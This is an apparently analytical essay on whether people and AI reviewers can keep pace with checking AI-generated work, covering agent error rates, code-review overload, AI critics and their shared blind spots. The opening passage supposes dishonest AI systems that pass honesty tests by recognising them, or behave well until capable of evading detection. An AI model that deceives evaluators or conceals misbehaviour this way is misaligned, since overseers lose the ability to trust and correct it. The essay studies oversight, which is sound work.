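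A conclusion can also be wrong when every result behind it is correct. Suppose five papers each present an honesty test that misses 10% of dishonest systems. If the misses are unrelated, only one dishonest system in 100,000 will pass all five tests. But if all five miss the same systems, perhaps because those systems can recognise a test, one in ten will pass. In that case, a safety assessment that multiplied the published miss rates together would underestimate the share of dishonest systems that pass by a factor of 10,000, even if every published rate were correct.

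Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. agree that experiments need interpreting, but differ on how far good experiments can correct bad judgment. In most sciences, researchers eventually discover that a theory is mistaken when one of its predictions fails. Carlsmith's plan should therefore work best for claims about systems that already exist. It is weaker for claims about much more capable systems, because the prediction that matters might fail only once the system is in use.

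Researchers could get some evidence of how good reviewers' judgment is by having them predict how a safety result will carry over to the next generation of models, then checking the predictions when those models arrive. After several generations, they would have a record of how accurate the predictions had been. But that record would provide little evidence about a system that behaves well until it is capable enough to get away with behaving badly.

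## Whether review keeps pace with longer tasks and greater volume

An AI agent has many chances to make a mistake in a long task, and the reviewer may need to catch every mistake. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of an error and the reviewer catches 60% of errors. An error then gets past review in 0.4% of steps (0.01 × 0.4), and the chance that a task of n steps contains at least one uncaught error is 1 − 0.996ⁿ. The table compares this reviewer with no review at all and with a much better reviewer.

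| Steps in the task | No review | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 33% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 39% |

To keep the chance of a surviving error at 5%, a reviewer would need to catch about 95% of errors over 100 steps and 99.5% over 1,000. Few of the reviewers in the experiments described so far came close to either rate. A more reliable agent would help just as much. With the reviewer that catches 60% of errors, an agent that made an error in about one step in 780 would also meet the 5% target over 100 steps.

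These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice they may cluster, because an agent that misunderstands a request will get many steps wrong. Suppose the agent makes as many errors as before, but all of them fall in a tenth of its 100-step tasks, ten in each. At most 10% of tasks can then end with a surviving error, instead of 33%. A reviewer who notices any of the ten errors can also send the whole task back, but all ten will look correct to a reviewer who shares the agent's misunderstanding.

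Adding reviewers may not solve the problem, since people tend to miss the same errors. Four reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 97%, enough for a 100-step task, only if each missed errors independently of the others.

The calculation also treats every error as equally easy to find. Some errors are obvious, for example because they crash the program at the next step, and the agent can fix them before anyone reviews the work. A wrong assumption at step 3 may cause no crash, and by step 100 most of the work may depend on it.

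### What time horizons imply for review

METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains that METR found that time by paying people with relevant expertise to attempt the tasks and averaging the times of those who succeeded. The models had no time limit.

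*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, about two hours for OpenAI's o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If horizons have kept doubling every seven months, the best models of December 2026 have a horizon of around 32 hours, or four working days. That figure is an extrapolation, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that results for a model may come some time after its release, or never. Estimates for long tasks also depend on a small sample, since only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take a person eight hours or more.

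A 12-hour horizon measures neither how long the agent works nor how long its work takes to check. In OpenAI's study of professional tasks, review took about 27% as long as doing the work. At that ratio, a 12-hour task would need more than three hours of review and a 32-hour task nearly nine. But the ratio could easily change with length. If a 32-hour task is translating a program that already has thorough tests, review might take an hour. If it is planning a company's move into a new market, the reviewer might need days to reconstruct the agent's choices.

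METR measures its time horizon on tasks whose answers can be marked right or wrong, so the horizon provides no evidence that people can judge equally long work that lacks a clear criterion. Even for code, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass the automatic tests.

A 50% success rate is also far below what most users need. Suppose the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task, much as the calculation above assumes for steps. A model that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks would then succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 1.8 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes. Users who delegate 12-hour tasks have to find out which ones failed.

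### More code than reviewers can read

Review capacity is the amount of work the available reviewers can check properly in a given time. If a team can review 100 pull requests a week and 135 arrive, the backlog grows by 35 a week and reaches 1,820 after a year. Long before that, the team will have to write less, assign more people to review, or spend less time on each pull request.

Review delays grow even before a team reaches capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, where work arrives at random, the average time from submission to finished review is the average length of one review divided by the share of capacity that is free. If reviewers are busy 80% of the time, they return a pull request in five times the length of a review, on average. If the number of pull requests then rises by an eighth, reviewers are busy 90% of the time and the average doubles to ten times the length of a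 review.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has had a much larger increase. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average code change submitted by a person contained 105.9% more significant lines than a year earlier. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and coding agents accounted for more than 80% of that rise. If the increases in size and number apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines (2.06 × 1.51). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has fallen, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

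Non-developers are adding to the volume. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of non-developers using its coding agent Codex on individual accounts grew 137-fold from August 2025. Some of them use it to write or debug code, and when that code goes into a shared program, a developer has to review it. The person who requested the code may not be able to answer the developer's questions about it.

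### From lines of code to finished software

If review limits how much software a company can finish, AI should increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

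Agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code running on the developer's own computer, increased lines of code by 741%, but pull requests by only 65% and releases (versions packaged for users) by 20%. Older tools that suggest code as the developer types increased lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%.

Developers chose when to adopt these tools, and someone about to start a big project has a good reason to try an agent, which could bias the results. Demirer and colleagues checked for this bias. The two groups' activity had followed similar trends before adoption, and the researchers also applied the same method to coding tools without AI. Any remaining bias would have to affect lines of code far more than releases to explain the pattern.

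Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which software passes through layers, from code to commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests and releases. At each layer people add their own effort to what arrives from the layer below, for example by reviewing a pull request before merging it. How much extra code helps then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If both inputs have equal weight, the formula for one layer is

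output = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where x is what arrives from the layer below and h is human effort, each measured relative to its level before AI. The power of −3 comes from the elasticity (1 − 1/0.25). If human effort stays at 1, doubling x increases output by 21%. Multiplying x by ten increases it by 26%, and no further increase in x can raise output beyond about 26%. With an elasticity of 1, ten times as much x would more than triple the output. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights give a ceiling of this kind when the elasticity is below 1. Raising the ceiling takes more human effort at that layer, or tools that replace some of it.

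The estimate covers all the human work at these stages, so it doesn't isolate review. A team that publishes a new version every month may keep doing so regardless of how much code it writes. People may also have produced less useful code than the extra lines suggest, since agents can write more lines than a task needs. MIT Sloan notes that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work without supervision, which leave the most to check afterwards.

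Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The data can't show whether this is because the apps are poor or because people need longer to discover them.

### Slower reviews at hundreds of firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured review more directly, using data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, partly because some took longer over security and legal approval. Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted agents with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them.

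They measured finished work by resolved issues, which are tasks a team marks as done once the code is in use. In the August 2026 version of the paper, agents increased the amount of code but had no statistically significant effect on resolved issues. The issues hadn't become larger either, judging by how long a model predicted each would take. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a November version with newer data and larger effects.

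| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Data run until | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change; a rise above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significance |

The November estimate for resolved issues is slightly above the highest figure consistent with the August data. The later data cover a different set of firms and five more months, during which agents were improving, so the results needn't conflict. But the estimate has changed this much in three months, and it may well change again.

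The August version already reported longer reviews, more comments and a larger share of code sent back for revision. The November version reported that the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Comments per pull request rose by 38.6% and the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, so the total number of comments rose by about 88% (1.357 × 1.386).

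Firms also seem to have moved people from writing code to checking it. The November version estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. A few days earlier, the programmer Chris Woodruff had written that most teams respond to the large volume of code by approving it without reading it. He withdrew that claim after seeing these results.

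Woodruff still had two reservations. Firms that pay to analyse their engineering work may be more disciplined than most, and a count of bug reports can miss a failure that takes a whole service offline. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed mentioned outages caused by AI-written code, after which the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve such code.

### A company that set out to double its output

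*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a different response at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

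The study compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, and used colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months to account for other trends. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience, to roughly 1.5 times the earlier level. The company's overall output had nearly doubled by the tenth month. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

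The number of pull requests each reviewer handled about doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers were covering more pull requests than people, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without commenting. Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) stayed flat, and so did later fixes.

Flat rates are less reassuring when output is growing. If developers revert 2% of changes and the number of changes doubles, they revert twice as many. Faults also take time to appear, and output approached double only in April 2026, the last month of the data, so developers had hardly any time to find faults in the code from the busiest period. On the other hand, the pull requests were larger, and larger changes have more room for errors, so a flat rate per pull request could mean fewer reverts per line.

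The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI, and the gains were almost entirely in newer projects. Reviewers at a company with mostly old code might face a smaller increase in volume, though each change could be harder to check.

### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company about their experience as reviewers. Most had heavy review loads. The researchers then surveyed 2,590 others there in July and August 2026. Only about 9% of the people they emailed responded, and struggling developers may have been more likely to respond.

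In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of respondents said keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. In other questions, the researchers asked how often a problem occurred and whether it had become more or less common since AI tools arrived.

| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
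| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

One developer said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another described trying to correct an author's AI agent through review comments, which left the reviewer doing the work and the author with no responsibility for it. Several said they used to read an experienced colleague's code less closely but no longer could, because they didn't know how much of it the colleague had read.

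People who used AI to help with reviews reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because those with the longest queues had the most reason to try it. The comparison is also weak because hardly anyone at the company had avoided AI review. About 82% had used it themselves, and only 1% had no experience of it. Among users, 68% said it made their reviews faster and 11% said it made them slower. Both results could be true if AI saved time on each review but the growth in the number and size of reviews outweighed the savings.

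Among respondents who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 71% said they now focus more on things like design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. This could be an improvement, since agents often get the purpose of a change wrong. It could also be happening because reviewers don't have time to read each line. The interviews contain support for both explanations.

### Overloaded or nominal

The evidence from hundreds of firms suggests that review still works but is overloaded. Reviewers take longer, comment more and send more code back, and bug reports haven't risen. At the company with the doubling target, the evidence suggests that review is becoming nominal, with people still approving each change but no longer examining it. The earlier study of pull requests from coding agents, in which reviewers approved more and commented less over time, could also be a case of nominal review.

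A steady rate of faults getting past review doesn't show that review is keeping pace. Suppose ten of every 100 pull requests are faulty and reviewers catch six, so four get through. If agents improve until only five are faulty, and reviewers relax until they catch only one, four still get through. The weaker review would become visible only when the agents took on harder work. If that work brought the number of faulty pull requests back to ten in 100, reviewers who still caught one in five would let eight through.

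Comments are also an imperfect sign of attention. Bots made about half of the comments at the company He and colleagues studied. If a bot has already pointed out the small faults in a pull request, a person may read it carefully and have nothing to add. A longer review does not necessarily mean more reading, either. A reviewer with 20 open pull requests may leave one waiting for two days and spend ten minutes reading it.

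Overload explains Chen and Stratton's data better than nominal review does. Reviewers who had stopped reading would have little reason to write more comments on each change or ask for more revisions, and firms would have little reason to move so much labour into review. At the company He and colleagues studied, nominal review is more likely, because approval without comment spread as the load doubled. But automated reviewers and better agents may have made up for some of the lost attention. The two findings are compatible because Chen and Stratton report an average across hundreds of firms, while He and colleagues studied a single firm that measured its success by merged pull requests.

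Several kinds of data could distinguish overloaded review from nominal review:

- **Audits of approved code.** A company could choose approved pull requests at random and have an expert examine each one thoroughly. If review is becoming nominal, the share with serious faults that the original reviewer should have caught will rise.
- **Planted faults.** If a company kept slipping known faults of the same difficulty into the queue, a falling catch rate would show that reviewers were missing more, whatever had happened to the quality of the agents' code.
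- **Histories of failures.** For each later failure, a company could record which change caused it, who reviewed that change and how long they spent. It would need to follow every change for the same length of time, so that recent code didn't look better merely because it was new.

The audits would have to be fairly large. If an expert examines 100 approved pull requests and finds no serious fault, the true share with serious faults could still be as high as 3%. To tell a share of 4% from one of 8%, a company might audit 300, which would turn up about 12 faulty changes at the lower rate and about 24 at the higher. At half an hour each, the audit would take 150 hours, a lot of extra work for people already behind on their reviews.

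Researchers also need to account for which agent wrote the code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracks merged pull requests from five coding agents and measures how often developers later rewrote or reverted the code. On several measures, the differences between agents were larger than those between agents and people. A company's fault rate could therefore change when it switches agents, even if its reviewers work exactly as before. The company with the doubling target switched from Cursor to Claude Code during the period that He and colleagues studied.

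### Choosing what people review

Meta responded to its backlog by no longer having people read every change. Its system, RADAR, sends riskier changes to human reviewers and puts the rest through automated checks. A statistical model scores each change by how likely it is to cause a serious failure, and an AI reviewer then examines those with low enough scores. RADAR can approve a change only if the AI reviewer classifies every part of it as a safe type, such as removing unused code, and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

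By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. Adams and colleagues report that developers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and that the changes caused serious failures a fiftieth as often.

These comparisons don't show that automated review is as good as human review, because RADAR handles the changes that were already least likely to cause trouble. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the score flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause serious failures. The other 90% would cause only 40% of the failures, so their failure rate would be less than half the average even before review. A fairer test would randomly assign low-risk changes to RADAR or a person and compare what went wrong afterwards.

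When a program makes the same fixed edit in thousands of places, such as replacing an old function name, engineers at Meta can approve the program once instead of reviewing each change. This works because the program follows an exact rule. An AI model's edits can differ from file to file, so Meta checks them individually.

Sorting by risk frees human time but leaves people with harder reviews. Suppose half of a team's pull requests take ten minutes to review and half take 50. Automating the short reviews would halve the number of human reviews but save only a sixth of the time. It would also leave reviewers with few easy changes to help them learn a new part of the program.

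### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument from software to the whole economy. They compare the cost of having an AI system do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost of doing the task falls as computing gets cheaper and AI systems learn more, but the cost of verifying falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on people's time and experience. Catalini and colleagues expect a growing share of work to become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. The value people get from AI would then depend on how much they can check, however much the systems produce.

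A simulation in Chen and Stratton's November version estimates this for software. If review stays as fast as it is now, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Five-year forecasts for such a fast-changing technology are very uncertain, but the large difference suggests that firms could gain a lot from faster review. Woodruff worries that this will tempt managers to make review only look faster, for instance by setting targets for the time to approval. Reviewers could meet such a target by using a tool that helps them understand changes sooner, but also by approving changes without reading them.

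Competition makes companies more tempted to skip verification, according to Catalini and colleagues, because a company that skips it keeps the savings while others bear part of the harm. In the earlier example, a company that loses 1,000 minutes to a missed error saves time on average by skipping the review. But if the same error also takes 4,000 minutes of customers' time, the average total for the company and its customers is 510 minutes without the review and 352 with it. Catalini and colleagues want rules that make companies pay for the harm their AI systems cause, which in this example would make the review worthwhile for the company too.

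Their argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how quickly verification costs are changing. Its weakest assumption is that human limits keep those costs high. For mathematics with a formal proof, most of the cost has already disappeared, since a computer can check millions of lines that nobody has read. Review capacity has also grown where firms wanted it, as the 43.4% rise in review labour shows. The theory is more convincing for work without an exact test, such as deciding whether a new feature is what customers need.

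Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable reviewers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, so a company that gives its entry-level tasks to AI will train fewer experts who could later check its work. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, mentions research, cited by Catalini and colleagues, that found employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by around 16%. Chen and Stratton found no significant fall in the number of engineers at firms that adopted agents, although their August data couldn't rule out a drop of up to 13.8%. Total employment could also stay steady while firms hired fewer beginners.

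In software, the shortage may be of people who know a particular program. According to the November version, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, compared with 17.2% if firms had assigned reviewers at random. A new hire therefore adds little capacity at first. Reviewing used to be one way to learn a program, but 62% of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed said their exchanges with the people whose code they review now feel less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed. They were almost evenly divided on whether review had become less useful for maintaining their own understanding of the code.

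## AI reviewers and outputs built to be checked

A company with too few people to check its AI outputs can have other AI systems do some of the checking, or ask for outputs that are easier to check. An AI reviewer is an AI system that looks for faults in work by a person or another AI. If the reviewer runs on the same model that produced the work, it can help only to the extent that the model can detect mistakes it would still make when writing.

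### Whether models check better than they produce

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the generation–verification gap within models a formal definition. Let J(f) be the average quality of the outputs of a model f. A checker g, which may be the same model, gives each output a score û_g, and a rule w turns the scores into weights, for example 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. The gap is

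gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

where f[w(û_g)] stands for the model's outputs after weighting. With a threshold, the gap is how much better the outputs that pass the check are than all the outputs together. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and, when it checks its own answers, catches 50% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones. Out of 100 answers it keeps 54 right ones and 20 wrong ones. About 73% of the answers it keeps are right, so the gap is 13 percentage points. This definition covers only reliability and ignores how much computing the check takes.

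Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model they tested answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26% but didn't help the three smaller versions. So a problem can be easy to check in the sense of P and NP and still be too hard for a particular model to check. The gap also grew with a stronger checker and shrank with a stronger producer, whose mistakes were harder to spot.

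Davidson and colleagues got a different result for facts. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. Every model learned to confirm the facts before it could produce them. After further training on unrelated material, the models' ability to produce the facts declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

The two results probably differ because the answers came from different sources. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, and a model that gives a wrong answer because it has learned something false will tend to accept that answer too. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested answers that someone else supplied. A model may therefore be useful for checking factual answers from other sources even if it gains little from rechecking its own.

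Davidson and colleagues also replaced some of the invented facts with new answers. When asked, the models gave the new answer, but they confirmed both the old and new answers as correct. An AI reviewer with this weakness could approve a report that names a company's former chief executive as the current one.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models check solutions to competition mathematics problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model then marked its own solutions. On all but a few problems, it judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly.

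That comparison is a weak test, because tossing a coin for each step would judge half the steps correctly even on a solution with only 30% of its steps right. A fairer measure averages the share of correct steps a checker accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects, so a coin scores 50% however many steps are right. Across all the solutions, GPT-5 scored 87% on this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71% and the older GPT-4.1 scored 56%. The published scores imply that Claude Sonnet 4 caught about 44% of wrong steps and GPT-4.1 about 14%, because both accepted nearly everything. These models are all more than a year old, but a user who checks work with a cheap model may still get one that approves almost anything.

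Pandit and colleagues found that letting a model reason for longer about each step made its verdicts more accurate, but taking a majority vote over up to 16 of its quick checks made hardly any difference.

### Choosing with an imperfect checker

One way to use a checker is to have a model produce several outputs and let the checker pick the best. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calculate how much an imperfect checker gains from this. Let G be an output's true quality and P the checker's score, each measured in standard deviations from its average. If G and P are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

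G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²)Z

where Z is noise that has nothing to do with the score. The checker picks the output with the highest P out of N. It has no information about Z, so Z averages zero in the output it picks, and the average quality of that output is ρ times the average highest score. For a perfect checker, ρ is 1. An imperfect checker therefore gets ρ times the gain of a perfect one.

Suppose an AI system's essays deserve 60 marks on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A perfect checker choosing the best of four would pick essays worth about 70 on average, while a checker with ρ = 0.5 would pick essays worth about 65. To reach 70, the weaker checker would have to choose from about 31 essays.

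Real scores often don't follow this pattern. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments, a checker judged short programs by their surface features without running them. Choosing programs by running them raised the average share of correct results from 8% to 83% as the number of candidates grew to 2,048. With the surface checker, the share peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 10%, because a larger pool contained more programs that merely looked right. In another experiment, language models whose scores correlated only weakly with correctness (about 0.12) still chose programs 74% as good as a perfect checker's choices from 32 candidates, because they were better at picking out the top programs than the correlation suggests. Testing a sample of the outputs a checker picks is therefore a better way to find out how well it works than relying on the formula.

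### People with an AI critic

OpenAI built an early AI reviewer, CriticGPT, to help the people who rated ChatGPT's answers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They also tried the bugs on an existing critic and looked for ones it sometimes missed. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rate highly. Because the contractors knew where a bug was, they could tell whether a fluent critique had missed it.

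CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the models reported many more trivial complaints and bugs that didn't exist than people did.

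Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, theirs were no more complete but listed fewer invented or trivial problems, so people contributed mainly by removing bad comments.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person rated such answers that poorly 6% of the time. The answers reviewed with critiques were ones CriticGPT had flagged, so the comparison shows that it could find suspicious answers as well as explain what was wrong with them. Some second raters may also have believed a mistaken critique.

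Later evidence on whether AI reviews help people is less encouraging. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more low-severity issues, but didn't find more high-severity ones, save time or feel more confident. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to particular places in the code. The paper also cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many automated comments but pull requests took longer to close on average. A reported flaw is usually easy to confirm, but working through trivial comments leaves a developer less time to look for serious flaws that the comments miss.

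### What current AI reviewers catch

Newer benchmarks measure AI reviewers on real pull requests with known faults. Yang, He and colleagues collected bugs from the histories of 98 open-source projects. People had found half of them in review, before the code was merged, and the other half only afterwards. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 174 bugs from popular Python projects that had all got past the original review. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 265 security flaws in large programs such as the Firefox browser.

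| Benchmark | AI reviewer | Known faults | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | Gemini Code Assist | Bugs people found after merging | 8% |
| Pereira and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, revising its own review | Bugs people found after merging | 34% |
| Yang, He and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Bugs people found after merging | 33% |
| Yang, He and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Bugs people found after merging | 64% |
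| Yang, He and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Bugs people found in review | 80% |
| Yang, Yang and colleagues | Eight models, from MiniMax M3 to Grok 4.6 | Security flaws | 33% to 78% |

In the first two benchmarks, the best reviewer caught about a third of the bugs in one and 72% in the other, mostly because the models and the kinds of bug were different. GPT-5-mini did almost equally well in both on bugs that had got past human review, and Claude Opus 5 is a much newer model. Over five months in 2026, the best Claude model's catch rate on Yang, He and colleagues' benchmark rose from 48% to 72%.

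Catch rates were up to 25.5% lower on a large company's private code. There, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowledge of the rest of the program or a test run. An AI reviewer's record on public code may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will do on a particular company's code.

None of these benchmarks gives a false alarm rate. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request, and Yang, He and colleagues checked only whether one of the first five identified the known bug. Pereira and colleagues also rated the other comments, and found that 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful even though it caught only 8% of the known bugs. A team that judged the tool by how useful its comments were would have greatly overestimated it.

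An AI reviewer can also comment on a file that contains a flaw but describe a different problem. This happened in 68% of the misses that Yang, Yang and colleagues analysed. For example, a flaw in the data-transfer program curl caused part of the program to use memory that had already been released. All eight models commented on the file, but four said that the program never released the memory. A developer who tried to fix that problem could have left the real flaw in place, although a careful one might have noticed it.

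Yang, He and colleagues calculate that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82% of the bugs. The figure is the half that people found in review plus 64% of the half they missed. This assumes that people would review as carefully with an AI reviewer as without one, and would act on every correct comment. The first assumption is especially doubtful.

### Errors that the writer and the reviewer share

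Adding AI reviewers catches fewer additional flaws than you would expect from their individual catch rates. All eight models in the security benchmark missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws. If they had missed flaws independently, the chance of all eight missing the same flaw would have been about one in 5,400, and together they would probably have found all 265. The four best models together found 241, and the other four added only one.

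Some flaws are harder for any reviewer to catch, so this overlap doesn't prove that similar training gave the models the same blind spots. The AI reviewers caught about seven in ten flaws whose cause lay in a single file, but fewer than four in ten whose cause was spread over five or more. Either way, a second AI reviewer's approval adds little if the first one missed the flaw for a reason that affects both.

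It is harder to tell whether a model is especially bad at reviewing its own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own mathematical solutions than in the other models' solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes may just have been subtler.

Public records of code review can't establish whether AI reviewers miss more faults in code written by the same model or a related one, because the records don't show which model wrote the code, which one reviewed it or which faults it contained. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) suggests testing this by planting known faults in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the writer, a related model and an unrelated one.

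### Rules that the code doesn't reveal

An unrelated model may also miss a fault if nothing in the code reveals it. Zietsman (2026) tested this in *The Specification as Quality Gate* with three sets of five Python functions, each with one planted bug. The first set had textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early, and Claude found all of them every time. The second set had code that broke the rules of a particular profession. One function estimated interest rates between two known points by a method that bond traders don't use. Claude missed this bug in all five reviews because the code implemented the wrong method correctly.

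Four AI reviewers, two of them built on Anthropic models, each reviewed every function in the third set five times. They found the bug in 57 of the 100 reviews. One function had swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini found the error every time, but Claude stated the swapped figures as the correct rule in all five of its reviews. No reviewer found the bug in another function, which broke a rule about which medical code can be a patient's main diagnosis.

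Zietsman chose the bugs to test this idea, so the results don't show how often such faults occur in practice. The second experiment accidentally suggested a remedy. The functions first came with descriptions that stated the professional rules, so Claude could check the code against the rules without already knowing them. Zietsman had to remove the descriptions to test what Claude could find on its own. Users can state a rule in their request to the reviewer, but only if they know the rule and think to include it.

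### People who leave it to the machine

An AI reviewer can also make the human reviewer less careful. Suppose a person alone catches 60% of faults, an AI reviewer catches 70%, and their misses are unrelated. Together they would catch 88%. If the person relaxes and catches only 20%, the total drops to 76%. That is still better than the person alone, but the additional missed faults are the ones the AI reviewer is worst at finding. In Yang, He and colleagues' data, people were better than AI reviewers at catching problems that would make the code hard to maintain.

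There is some indirect evidence that people pay less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source projects for AI research and development and found that human comments per thousand lines of code fell over time for all kinds of pull request. Among "fleet operators", the contributors who automated most heavily, fewer than 30% of pull requests had a formal review by another person, and only 3% to 7% had any human comments on particular lines.

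These figures cover AI-written code, and they don't show whether an AI reviewer had checked it before a person did. They also don't measure missed faults, and comments per line can fall because agents write longer code. A company could get better evidence by planting faults in pull requests, hiding the AI reviewer's comments on a random half of the requests, and comparing how many faults people find in each half.

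### When a model writes the criterion

Instead of relying on an AI reviewer's opinion, a developer can have a model write tests and then run them on every version of the code. The tests become the criterion, so any mistake in them affects every version they are used to check. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models are much worse at writing a criterion than at judging one answer at a time. Models that were fairly good at telling whether a program was correct wrote test suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. The suites often included requirements that weren't in the specification.

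The same thing can happen with an answer key. Suppose a quiz asks for a capital city on the Danube, and an AI-written key accepts Vienna, Budapest and Belgrade. A student who correctly answers Bratislava will lose the mark. A teacher who reads through the key will find nothing to object to, because all three entries are correct. When Chen and colleagues planted mistakes in such lists, models reviewing them noticed a wrong entry six to seven times as often as a missing one.

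Most of the models in this study were open models that answered without reasoning first. Reasoning closed the gap for GPT-5.1 on tasks where a simple rule decided which answers were valid. It helped less with test suites. A version of Claude Opus improved, but the criteria it wrote were still worse than its own judgments, and GPT-5.1 didn't improve at all.

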